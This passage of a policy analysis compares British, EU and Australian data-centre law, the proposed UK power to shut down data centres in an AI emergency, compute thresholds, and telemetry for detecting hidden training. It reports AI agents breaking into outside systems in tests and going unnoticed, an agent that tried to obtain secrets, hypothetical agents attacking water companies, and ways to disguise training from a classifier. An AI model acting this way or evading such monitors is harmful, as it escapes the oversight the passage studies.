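The Critical Entities Resilience Directive, also from 2022, deals with floods, accidents, sabotage and terrorism, and provides for background checks on staff in sensitive jobs. Member states had until July 2026 to identify the companies it covers, including those in digital infrastructure. Article 8 exempts digital infrastructure companies from the directive's main duties, on the reasoning that NIS2 already covers their physical security. But identification still puts a company in NIS2's stricter class regardless of its size,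 and a member state can choose to demand more.

The European Commission has a separate plan for AI infrastructure, the Cloud and AI Development Act. When the Commission announced it in April 2025, the main aim was to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission also wanted secure European cloud services for the most sensitive uses. Both aims concern how much computing Europe has and who controls it, so the plan as announced is more industrial policy than AI safety policy.

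### Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act

Amendments in 2021 extended Australia's 2018 Act to data storage and processing. The Act has no megawatt threshold either. It covers a commercial data centre if the operator knows that it stores or processes data for a government body, or "business critical data" for the owner of other critical infrastructure. Business critical data includes personal information about at least 20,000 people. Because an operator may not know what its customers store, the Act requires owners of critical infrastructure to tell their data providers when those providers hold such data. A hospital with an intensive care unit counts as critical infrastructure, so if it sent Tern messages from enough patients, it would have to tell the company it had hired to process them that they were business critical data.

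Australia's approach comes closest to basing regulation on who would suffer if a data centre failed. Its weakness is that information about who relies on a site has to pass through the supply chain, and the company that runs the building may be several contracts away from a user such as a hospital.

Operators covered by the Act must tell the government who owns and controls the site. Most must also keep a written programme for managing cyber, physical, staff and supply chain risks, and report on it each year. Operators have 12 hours to report a cyber incident that materially disrupts essential goods or services, and 72 hours to report one with a lesser effect on the site. A cyber incident must involve an unauthorised act, such as a break-in, so an ordinary breakdown doesn't qualify.

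The government assistance powers go well beyond anything in NIS2. They apply when an incident affects critical infrastructure, there is a material risk of serious harm to Australia's stability, defence or national security, and no other regulatory system would deal with the incident effectively. The home affairs minister can then authorise officials to demand information. The minister can also authorise them to order a company to take, or stop taking, a specified action, but only if the company is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident itself.

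As a last resort, and only if the prime minister and the defence minister agree, the minister can ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, to intervene directly in the company's computers, including by disconnecting them. The powers to demand information and order action originally covered only cyber incidents, but amendments in 2024 extended them to serious incidents of any kind, such as floods. The agency can still intervene only in cyber incidents.

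Parliament wrote these powers for companies under attack. They could also apply if a model in a Melbourne data centre were attacking the electricity grid, because the grid is critical infrastructure and the government can probably give an order to a company in another of the Act's sectors. The government would be acting because of the damage to the grid, and it would have to wait until an incident was at least imminent. It could not act only because a model had shown dangerous abilities in a test.

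| | Britain (Bill as introduced) | EU (NIS2) | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Not yet law | In force, though some national laws are late | In force |
| What brings a data centre in | IT load of 1 MW or more | Provider's staff, turnover and assets | Government customers, or critical data from other infrastructure |
| Developer's private training site | Covered from 10 MW | Excluded as a data centre service | Usually outside |
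| Reporting deadlines | 24 and 72 hours | 24 and 72 hours, then about a month | 12 or 72 hours, for cyber incidents |
| Near misses | Reportable if the impact could have been significant | Voluntary | Usually not reportable |

### Three incidents at a 50-megawatt site

Suppose identical 50-megawatt AI sites stand in Leeds, in an EU country that has adopted NIS2, and in Melbourne. Suppose also that the British Bill is in force and that the Melbourne site's customers are important enough to bring it under the Australian Act. At each site, a colocation operator runs the building, a cloud provider installs accelerators, and Tern's developer rents some of them to serve hospitals.

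Suppose the cooling fails at each data centre and half the computers shut down for six hours. The operator in Leeds must report the failure to Ofcom and warn its customers. The EU operator must also report it, because availability suffered for more than an hour. In both places, the cloud provider may have to file its own report. The operator in Melbourne has no 12-hour or 72-hour reporting deadline, because nobody did anything unauthorised, but it should include the failure in its annual report if the impact was significant. If a spare chiller had started just in time to prevent the shutdown, only the operator in Leeds might have had to report anything.

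A month later, an intruder uses a cooling contractor's password to enter the building's control system. All three operators would probably have to report this even if the computers kept running. The Leeds intrusion would probably count because it could have had a significant impact, and the EU rules cover malicious access capable of causing severe disruption. In Australia, the 72-hour deadline applies because the access was unauthorised and affected the security of the site's systems.

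The intruder then gets into the cloud provider's network and copies Tern's weights. Tern still works and the hospitals notice nothing, but a customer's confidential data has been stolen, and the cloud provider would probably have to report the theft under all three laws. Infrastructure law can be stronger here than California's SB 53, which does not cover thefts of weights that injure nobody. But the British Bill would require the cloud provider to report the nature and impact of the incident, not what the stolen model can do, so the provider might describe the theft as the loss of one customer's files.

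In the last case, a customer of the cloud provider uses a model running at the data centre to break into a large water company, while the site's power, cooling and networks keep working without fault. All three laws would require the water company to report a serious break-in. The data centre operator would not have to report it in the EU, because its own service has not been compromised, or in Australia, because the attack has not affected its site. In the EU, the model's developer might separately have to report a serious incident under the AI Act.

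The British Bill is harder to interpret. It defines an incident as an event that harms, or could harm, the operation or security of computer systems, without specifying whose systems. Reportable data centre incidents include those with "any other impact" in the country that is significant. Read literally, this could cover an attack launched from the data centre, although the government's explanations all concern failures of the service itself. The operator also has to report only what it is aware of, and a colocation company can't see what its tenants' customers are doing. The cloud provider is more likely to notice an attack, but its duty in the Bill as introduced was narrower and covered only incidents that affected the systems behind its own service.

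If the customer had asked the model for help with a biological weapon instead, no computer system would have been harmed, and none of the three infrastructure laws would require anyone to report it. They also wouldn't require a report if Tern spent a month putting heart attack patients at the bottom of the queue, because its files would be intact and it would still answer every request on time.

### How much of the AI these laws can see

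These laws mostly treat AI like any other customer's workload. They would apply if Tern went offline or someone stole it. They would also apply if enough hospitals came to depend on it, at least in Australia, where the hospitals must report this, and in Britain if a regulator chose to designate its developer as a critical supplier. None of these duties depends on how capable the model is or how it behaves in normal operation.

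Britain would regulate a 50-megawatt site that a developer owns and uses only to train its own models, because the site uses a lot of power. The EU would leave it out of the data centre rules because it serves no customers, and Australia would probably do the same. The EU and Australia have the better rule if the aim is to keep hospitals and banks running, but Britain is right to include the site if the aim is to protect the weights of an unreleased model, even though its threshold was not designed for that.

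Some members of the House of Lords wanted the Bill to deal with AI more directly. Another of Baroness Kidron's amendments would have added "an AI product or service" to the digital services the Bill regulates, alongside search engines and cloud computing. Its stated purpose was to find out whether the definition already included large language models and chatbots. A company offering a model online might fit the definition of cloud computing, which covers on-demand remote access to shared software, but the Bill as introduced never mentions models. The government has since moved partly in this direction. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that an amendment tabled on 19 October is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring.

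## The view that ministers need a power to shut down data centres in an AI emergency

The data centre laws of Britain, the EU and Australia are mostly meant to keep computers running. Some British politicians also want ministers to be able to turn the computers off if an AI system starts damaging the services people depend on. In 2026 they tried twice to add that power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and the government refused.

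### Two attempts in Parliament

Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, made the first attempt to create such a power. In a debate on 2 June, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), he named two types of national emergency that Britain should plan for: climate and nature, and AI and data centres. He worked with the campaign group ControlAI to propose "last-resort" powers as new clause 12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists eleven other sponsors: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent.

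ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes Sobel's warning to The Telegraph that superintelligent AI beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike. ControlAI adds that the clause could be the first law to define superintelligence. This oversells the clause, because the word appears only in a list of dangers that ministers would have to report on every six months, and the shutdown power does not depend on it.

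The Commons debated the clause on 16 June alongside many other proposals. In the UK Parliament's record, Sobel argues that having data centres in Britain lets the government regulate them, while other speakers worry more about Chinese components and the country's reliance on American cloud companies. The clause did not become part of the Bill.

In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports that he called it a "vital safety net" that would halt a runaway system before it could compromise critical national infrastructure. The government rejected the idea in September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, says the government's reason was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little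 if it remained available elsewhere.

Ministers did not seem to apply this argument consistently. Howse had reported a week earlier that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, and such restrictions would have the same weakness. They also declined to support Sobel's separate Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would ban the development of superintelligent AI. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that they did not rule out narrower measures.

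On 12 October the government announced that it would consider how to respond to incidents involving autonomous AI agents and how companies might report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objects that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

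A week later the government tabled its own amendment on AI cyber incidents. Miller explains in *Cyber security* that it lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reads it more broadly, as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Much will depend on the secondary legislation, which Telecompaper says will follow a consultation with industry. When MPs considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, asked the minister for an example of what the AI clause would capture, and he said he might have to write to her.

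Gathering information about an incident is no substitute for a power to stop one in progress. The Bill did not appear to contain such a power in early December, when it was about to return to the Lords.

### How Sobel's clause would work

New clause 12 would let the government make regulations that allow the Secretary of State to order the shutdown of a whole data centre or only of AI systems running in it. The clause would not itself give ministers that power.

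The Secretary of State could do this in an "AI security or operational emergency", which means having reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. Something has compromised the security or operation of a computer system that the Bill covers.
2. An AI system running in a data centre caused this or contributed to it, whether on its own or under someone's direction.
3. The compromise poses a catastrophic risk, meaning it is reasonably likely to contribute to large-scale disruption of essential services, a significant weakening of national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

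An AI system that broke into the electricity grid's control systems would probably qualify, but one that gave somebody a workable recipe for a biological weapon would not, however many lives were at risk, because it would not have compromised any computer system.

The AI must also be available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to operators of essential services. If a developer lost control of a model during internal tests, before anyone in Britain could use it, the model would fall outside the definition. This is a strange gap, since the clause would also require ministers to report on the development of AI that could escape human oversight.

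The regulations would require data centre operators to prepare for a shutdown order by installing the necessary equipment, maintaining a secure channel to the Secretary of State and taking part in regular emergency exercises. These duties would also cover sites used for training. After a shutdown, an operator could not reopen until it had reported on the incident and taken measures to prevent another.

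An operator that failed to meet these requirements would commit an offence. If the Secretary of State reasonably believed that an operator was committing this offence or was about to, officials could themselves close the building or turn off the systems. The clause does not separately make it an offence to ignore a shutdown order, though the regulations could presumably do so by making compliance one of the requirements.

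Parliament would learn of an order afterwards. The Secretary of State would have seven days to give Parliament a report setting out the reasons for the order, and would have to take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House.

The operator or AI provider could apply to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements or order compensation. But the clause guarantees this right only when officials step in to enforce the rules. An operator that obeyed the order without enforcement would probably have to seek judicial review, in which a court considers whether a decision was lawful but not usually whether it was wise. Hospitals and other customers would get no new rights.

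The power has few conditions, although its supporters call it a last resort. Unlike an Australian minister, the Secretary of State could give an order even if the developer or cloud provider was willing and able to stop the system itself.

### Whether there would be an emergency, and who would notice

The clause is worth passing only if such an emergency is possible and ministers would recognise it in time. Closing a site must also stop the system and do less harm than leaving the site running, and ministers' existing powers must be inadequate.

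There is good evidence that attackers can use AI against important public services. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the speed and nature of a major attack on the Department for Work and Pensions indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* also reports that he said the NCSC had heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The NCSC expects that by 2028 criminals will probably have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure in Britain, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

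But the attack on the department seems to have fallen well short of Sobel's threshold. Officials took services offline as a precaution, benefit payments continued, and Burnham said there was no evidence that anyone had taken personal data. If the attackers were people using AI as a tool, closing the data centre that ran it might only have made them switch to another model.

It is harder to judge how likely an AI system is to cause a catastrophe on its own. AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests in July, but did not cause a catastrophe. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* describes a letter of 29 November in which the government's AI Security Institute warned Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though the institute called this highly uncertain. This evidence still justifies making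 plans, because governments routinely prepare for disasters they consider unlikely. It is a weaker argument for a power that could do serious damage if a minister used it by mistake.

Ministers might easily miss the start of an emergency. Mondaq reports that the agents in OpenAI's July tests exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, and OpenAI was much better placed to notice than a minister would be. Sobel's clause would do little about this, because it would require data centre operators to be ready to obey a shutdown order but wouldn't require anyone to watch for signs of an emergency.

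The October amendment might help ministers learn what warning signs look like. But Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, points out that companies would still report near misses to the government voluntarily, if at all. His company's defences stopped one of its own agents when it tried to obtain secrets from live systems. He expects there would be no duty to report such an event, although it may be the best warning available.

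Another proposal in the June debate would have required the national incident response team to share technical information about incidents involving machine learning with the AI Security Institute within 72 hours. That would have given the evidence to people who can interpret it, though three days is a long time in a cyberattack.

Martin (2026) reports in *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that a House of Lords committee called Britain "underprepared" for potentially catastrophic risks, including familiar ones such as cyberattacks from Russia, China and Iran.

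Supporters of the clause can reply that ministers could act before they fully understood an attack, because they would need only reasonable grounds for belief, and that regular exercises would make them faster. Washington's June order to Anthropic shows that a government can move quickly on disputed evidence. It also shows the harm a low standard of proof can cause, since customers lost Fable 5 for nineteen days.

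### One order, three countries

Suppose an American company runs Heron, a service whose AI agents write software and do office work. Heron uses 50,000 accelerators in the United States, 30,000 in Finland and 20,000 in Britain. The British machines are in two rented data centres that also host the patient records of a dozen hospitals. Heron agents start breaking into the control systems of British water companies, and the Secretary of State orders both sites to close.

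The agents on the British machines stop. But Heron's software automatically sends work to whichever site has room. If the service was using 70% of its capacity before the order, the foreign sites can take on everything the British ones were doing:

70,000 ÷ 80,000 = 87.5% of the remaining capacity

Customers might notice slightly slower answers. The agents in the United States and Finland can keep attacking the water companies over the internet, so the order has taken a fifth of Heron's machines offline and may not have stopped the attack.

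The hospitals lose access to their records immediately. A hospital that keeps its main system at one site and its backup at the other loses both. Even after the attack ends, the sites can't reopen until the operators finish their incident reports and preventive measures.

The Secretary of State could instead use the other half of the power to order the shutdown of Heron alone. The hospital records would then stay online if they were on separate machines. A building operator could cut the power to Heron's racks if it knew which ones they were. If Heron shared machines with other customers, the cloud provider would have to stop it through software. The regulations would need to specify who receives the order, because the clause places its preparation duties on data centre operators, and many of them can't tell one tenant's software from another's.

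This order would do much less damage, but it too would leave four-fifths of Heron running. To stop the rest, ministers would need the company that controls Heron to shut down every copy, or perhaps only the account of a customer who had set the agents to work. The American government could probably compel the company to act, as it did with Anthropic. The British government could ask it to act and threaten its business in Britain, but an order to a British data centre would have no effect in Finland.

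The government's objection is therefore strong in a case like Heron's, but weaker if the British machines are doing something that others can't. If the model's weights existed only in Britain, closing the sites might stop it completely. If the water companies accepted connections only from British addresses, a closure might at least give their engineers an hour to disconnect the control systems. The government's reason for refusing the power also concerns access to dangerous models, which is a different problem from an attack already under way on British computers.

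Supporters can also argue that stopping a service like Heron will take several countries acting together, and that Britain can't join in if it is unable to stop its own fifth. Burnham himself wants an international agreement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles for it, the first of which is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Ben Lake, one of the clause's sponsors, has called for international standards because AI systems operate across national borders, which is much the same reason the government gave for refusing the power.

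In a real emergency, ministers would know less about the side effects than they do in the Heron example. Onwurah told the Commons in June that Amazon and Microsoft hold 70% to 80% of the public cloud market, and that nobody in government tracks how far departments depend on them. The Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins said that about 55% of central government organisations have more than 60% of their systems in the cloud, mostly with two American providers. An order against a large cloud site could therefore shut down parts of the state that the minister had not considered.

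New clause 12 would not require operators to keep a list of the essential services at each site, or require the Secretary of State to weigh the harm of a closure before ordering one. Both requirements would be easy to add. Requiring orders to target only the AI system, where practicable, would also help. Closing an entire site makes most sense when it has hardly any other tenants, as at a developer's own training cluster. But the clause's definition of an emergency would probably not cover an unreleased model there.

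### What ministers could order without the clause

Clause 43 of the Bill already lets the Secretary of State give directions to regulated companies to deal with risks to national security. In September the government proposed extending this power, in amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026). Ministers could then also direct other companies whose activities are essential to the economy or daily life, or that supply goods or services those activities depend on. In an urgent case they could bring a company under the power immediately, through regulations that would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them.

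On the face of it, a direction could require a data centre operator to cut the power to Heron's racks. Clause 43 does not mention AI, but the Bill counts anything that harms the security, availability or reliability of a computer system as a compromise. So ministers would not have to show that a foreign enemy was responsible, but they would have to believe that national security was at risk.

The September amendments also include "vendor-related directions", which concern products or services that a company buys. Ministers could tell a water company to stop using, disable or remove a product if they thought its use threatened national security. If the water companies had installed Heron themselves, this might be the best order available, because it would remove the AI from the water system without affecting the data centres or hospital records. It would not stop agents attacking from outside.

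These powers come with weaker parliamentary scrutiny than Sobel's. He wanted a report to Parliament within seven days and a debate. According to a ministerial letter quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026), the government would normally show Parliament copies of its national security directions, but could use "alternative options for scrutiny" where security prevented this. Clement-Jones also proposed letting companies penalised under this part of the Bill appeal to a tribunal, which would have considered the merits of the penalty as well as its legality.

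Britain also has a general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Part 2 lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to national security. Threats to human welfare include loss of life and disruption to water, energy, money, communications, transport or health services. An AI attack that seriously threatened the water supply would qualify, whether people or the AI itself initiated it.

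The King makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice, or a senior minister makes them if waiting for the King would cause serious delay. The emergency must have begun or be about to begin, the need must be urgent, and existing law must be too slow or possibly too weak to deal with it. The regulations must also be proportionate. They can ban activities, allow property to be requisitioned or destroyed, and make disobedience an offence. They lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even if approved, they lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones.

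Regulations like these could almost certainly close a data centre. But British governments have been very reluctant to use the Act's emergency powers, and relied on other laws even during the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials would be drafting the rules during the attack, and the operator might never have practised a shutdown.

Ministers would therefore probably have the legal authority to shut down Heron in Britain without new clause 12, at least once the Bill is in force. But they might lack a way to do it quickly and without taking the hospitals offline too. The most useful part of the clause is the duty to install the equipment, set up a secure channel and rehearse. In August the NCSC urged organisations to keep the ability to shut down their own AI agents, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026), but this was only advice. Parliament could make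 preparation compulsory for large data centres and cloud providers without creating a new power to close them.

### Off switches in other countries

Of the laws already in force, Australia's emergency powers come closest to a power to shut down data centres in an AI emergency. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports a proposed AI Kill Switch Act in the United States. The EU has a slower power over models. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses. This power would apply to the company that controls Heron, but a recall from the European market might not stop the copies running in America.

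California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to stop training and running the models they controlled. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to be able to shut off the resources that a very large customer was using to train or run models. A cloud provider with that capability could turn off Heron and leave the hospital records running. Developers would also have had to take into account the risk that a shutdown would itself disrupt critical infrastructure, a requirement that new clause 12 lacks.

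## Whether power use, computing capacity or workload reveals the AI that matters

A law that puts duties on data centres needs a rule for deciding which ones it covers. Legislators can go by how much electricity a site supplies to its computers, how much computing its chips can do, or what the site does and for whom. How well any of these rules works depends on which AI the legislators are worried about. They may be worried about a service that hospitals rely on, which may run on quite a weak model, or about a model that can break into a water company's computers, which may have no customers yet.

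### What a megawatt can train

Power use is the easiest of the three to check, because a large site needs a grid connection and can't easily hide it. What a power threshold would catch depends on how much electricity each chip needs, and a deal from May 2026 gives a reasonable estimate. Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 NVIDIA chips, according to Deccan Herald's *Anthropic's CEO says it could grow by 80 times this year*. Formosa Deportiva's *Director ejecutivo antropico dice que el crecimiento de 80 veces* puts that capacity at more than 300 megawatts, which works out to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

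Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an NVIDIA H100 with 16-bit numbers, and that a training run gets 40% of that speed out of it. A site with 100,000 of these chips would draw 140 megawatts:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

The table applies the same assumptions to other sites. Its last column assumes that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability sixfold each year. "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates about the same rate.

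| IT load | Chips | Time to perform 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to reach the same ability two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 700 | 11 years | 16 weeks |
| 10 MW | 7,100 | 13 months | 11 days |
| 140 MW | 100,000 | 29 days | 19 hours |
| 300 MW | 214,000 | 14 days | 9 hours |

Britain's Bill would cover data centres from 1 megawatt, or from 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner. A 1-megawatt site would take 11 years to complete a frontier training run, so the lower threshold is far below what frontier training needs with today's methods. One megawatt powers roughly 750 H100s, the number at which the new American rule on foreign rentals applies, although the two governments had quite different purposes. The register in the 2023 executive order started much higher, at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the full speed of the 140-megawatt site.

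As methods improve, sites below a fixed power threshold can train increasingly capable AI. After two years of sixfold annual gains, the 10-megawatt site could train in 11 days a model as capable as one that would take it 13 months now. At threefold a year, the low end of the range that Barnett cites, it would need 45 days. Newer chips shorten these times further because they do more computing per watt. To keep covering every site able to reach today's 10²⁶ FLOP level of ability within a month, a government would have to lower a 140-megawatt threshold to about 4 megawatts after two years of sixfold annual gains, even if chips did not improve.

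These figures may exaggerate how quickly small sites become dangerous, because the best methods are partly secret and a small operator may not have them. But however fast the methods spread, lowering the threshold to 4 megawatts would bring in a great many sites that do no AI work, because an electricity bill doesn't show whether the power was used for email or training.

### Counting chips

A regulator could exclude email servers by counting only AI accelerators and adding up their speeds, but most of the owners it found would still not be frontier developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing power in May was equivalent to about 20 million H100 chips, enough to fill 200 sites of 100,000 chips each, and that most of it was used outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI considers its estimates of developers' shares more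 tentative than its usual data, and expects OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares to grow.

A register based on capacity can also miss a change in who uses a data centre. SpaceX owns both Colossus 1 and xAI, a developer that competes with Anthropic. When Anthropic took over the computing at Colossus 1, a register listing only the building, chips and owner would have needed no correction. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore estimates what each developer uses separately from what it owns. Some developers rent most of their computing, while others get it from a parent company that may also rent chips to their rivals, as Google does to Anthropic.

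The regulator would need records from several companies to add up the computing used for one model. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's, Google's and NVIDIA's chips, according to Banker's *Anthropic разширява партньорството с Google и Broadcom за повече изчислителна мощност* (2026). Officials can use a chip register to identify which companies to ask about a model, but they would still have to ask them.

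### Frontier models below 10²⁶

A disclosure on 4 December 2026 challenged compute thresholds for models more directly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer and one of its co-founders, wrote that the company had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Many of the models took far less than that, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the disclosure. In a second IT之家 report, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, says that outsiders had generally overestimated the figures and that much of the recent growth in ability came from better algorithms.

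Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted a note by Ethan Mollick, a business professor, who said Anthropic had told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic also said that its future models would be much bigger. Its later models have been far more capable, but most of those released this year still fall below California's threshold.

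In 2024, Belfield expected a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to cover too many systems over time, so he wanted it to rise and keep covering only a small number of frontier systems. McCandlish explains in the second IT之家 report that Anthropic now wants a lower threshold, with large developers' models facing regulation from 10²⁵ FLOP. He expects the change to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors', because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently. He also blames reliance on the old threshold for leaving the Hugging Face attack outside regulation. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack.

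A threshold of 10²⁵ would match the EU's and cover Tern. But if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a tenfold cut would make up for only about 15 months of progress, and legislators would then have to lower the threshold again.

Training size can also rank models in the wrong order. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. Kaplan objects that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing this loss. In his comparison, OpenAI's o3 has a worse loss than its GPT-4.5 (0.902 against 0.876) but a higher score on an index of ability (149 against 137), so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model,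 first.

Loss and compute are different measures, and a compute total that includes reinforcement learning avoids only part of this problem. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives the example of xAI's Grok 4, which had more pretraining than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

The operation is also an inconsistent unit of computing, because chips can perform more operations per second on shorter numbers. NVIDIA's Rubin chips process 8-bit numbers 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones, according to a comment by Vladimir Nesov in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). If a law counts both kinds of operation equally, a developer that switches to 8-bit numbers can cross the law's threshold in less than a quarter of the time on the same chips, without its model being four times as capable.

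### What supporters of thresholds can reply

The LessWrong discussion began with the claim that Anthropic's disclosure is very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One such plan would let developers publish their training methods, on the assumption that governments were monitoring every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to do so. Another commenter concluded that a pause in AI development could not last as long as the plan's designers had hoped.

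Nesov replies that the danger depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need. Kaplan wrote about most Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods have cut the requirement to a third, so matching it today would still take about 10²⁶. The numbers are guesses, but the argument is sound. A threshold can miss many ordinary models and still be useful if it catches the few that could cause a catastrophe. It would work only for a limited time, though, because two more improvements of the same size would lower Nesov's figure to about 10²⁵.

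A better defence concerns sites rather than individual training runs. A developer needs far more computing power than its final run uses, because it must first test many methods. Transformer quotes an Anthropic researcher who says such experiments are essential before committing to a long and costly run. McCandlish also stresses that computing power is still important to AI research and development. Inventing an efficient method may therefore require a very large data centre, even if a modest one is enough to use it, so a register of large sites would probably still include the companies at the frontier.

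Compute governance seems most useful for finding out who is ahead, and least useful for controlling how far dangerous abilities spread afterwards. It probably won't identify a group that steals or copies the leader's method a year later.

Compute thresholds are still useful because they are easy to apply, and a false alarm may only create some paperwork for a developer. A legislator can reasonably use a threshold to decide which developers must test their models, but treating everything below it as safe is much harder to justify.

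### What an operator can observe

The company that runs a building can measure its electricity use and heat, and knows who comes in and which tenant has which room. A cloud provider also has billing records and network logs of how much data passed between a customer's chips. The provider may be able to read counters on the chips, which measure how busy they are, how much memory they are using and how hot they are.

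These records don't show what the computing is for. If Tern's developer trained one version of the model to sort patients' messages and another to write malware, on the same chips and with the same amount of data, the bills and power readings could be almost identical. The records also don't show how capable the finished model is.

A provider that controls a customer's machines may be technically able to inspect what they are running, although its contract will usually forbid this. Confidential computing prevents such inspection by keeping the customer's model and data encrypted in memory and decrypting them only inside a protected part of the chip. Hospitals and developers have good reasons to want this protection, and a government that worries about stolen model weights should want it too. But it could make it impossible for cloud providers to carry out a duty to inspect what their customers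 are running.

Encryption doesn't hide the number of chips or their electricity use. The same hardware can also produce a signed statement of which program it has loaded, and a regulator could ask the customer for that statement instead of asking the provider to inspect the workload. Belfield describes another check, which Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. An auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

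### How researchers tell training from inference

Physical measurements have become good at showing whether a chip is training a model or running one. Training software runs the model forwards, as in inference, then works backwards to calculate how to adjust each of the model's numbers. The backward part takes about twice as much computing as the forward part, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text.

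During training, thousands of chips compute, exchange results and start again together about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in unison. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes power dropping from near full load to 20–25% within seconds when many chips pause, and recovering just as fast. Demand for inference varies more randomly, since users send requests when they like. Operators can often connect more servers than the power supply could support at full load, because the servers rarely peak at the same moment. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that inference left about 21% headroom for these extra servers, while training left only about 3%.

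Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to recognise training from counters inside the chips. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, reading nine counters once a second, and trained a classifier on the readings. It distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they then devised ways to disguise training, such as slowing the chip down or mixing training with inference, and improved the classifier in response. It did worst against new disguises designed by someone who had studied how an earlier version worked, recognising 43–87% of those runs.

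An accuracy of 98% sounds better than it would feel in use. The classifier caught 98.9% of training but also raised false alarms on 3.1% of other work. Suppose a cloud provider checks 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training:

100 × 98.9% ≈ 99 correct alarms

9,900 × 3.1% ≈ 300 false alarms

About three alarms in four would be wrong. The provider could make the classifier more cautious, but it would then miss more training.

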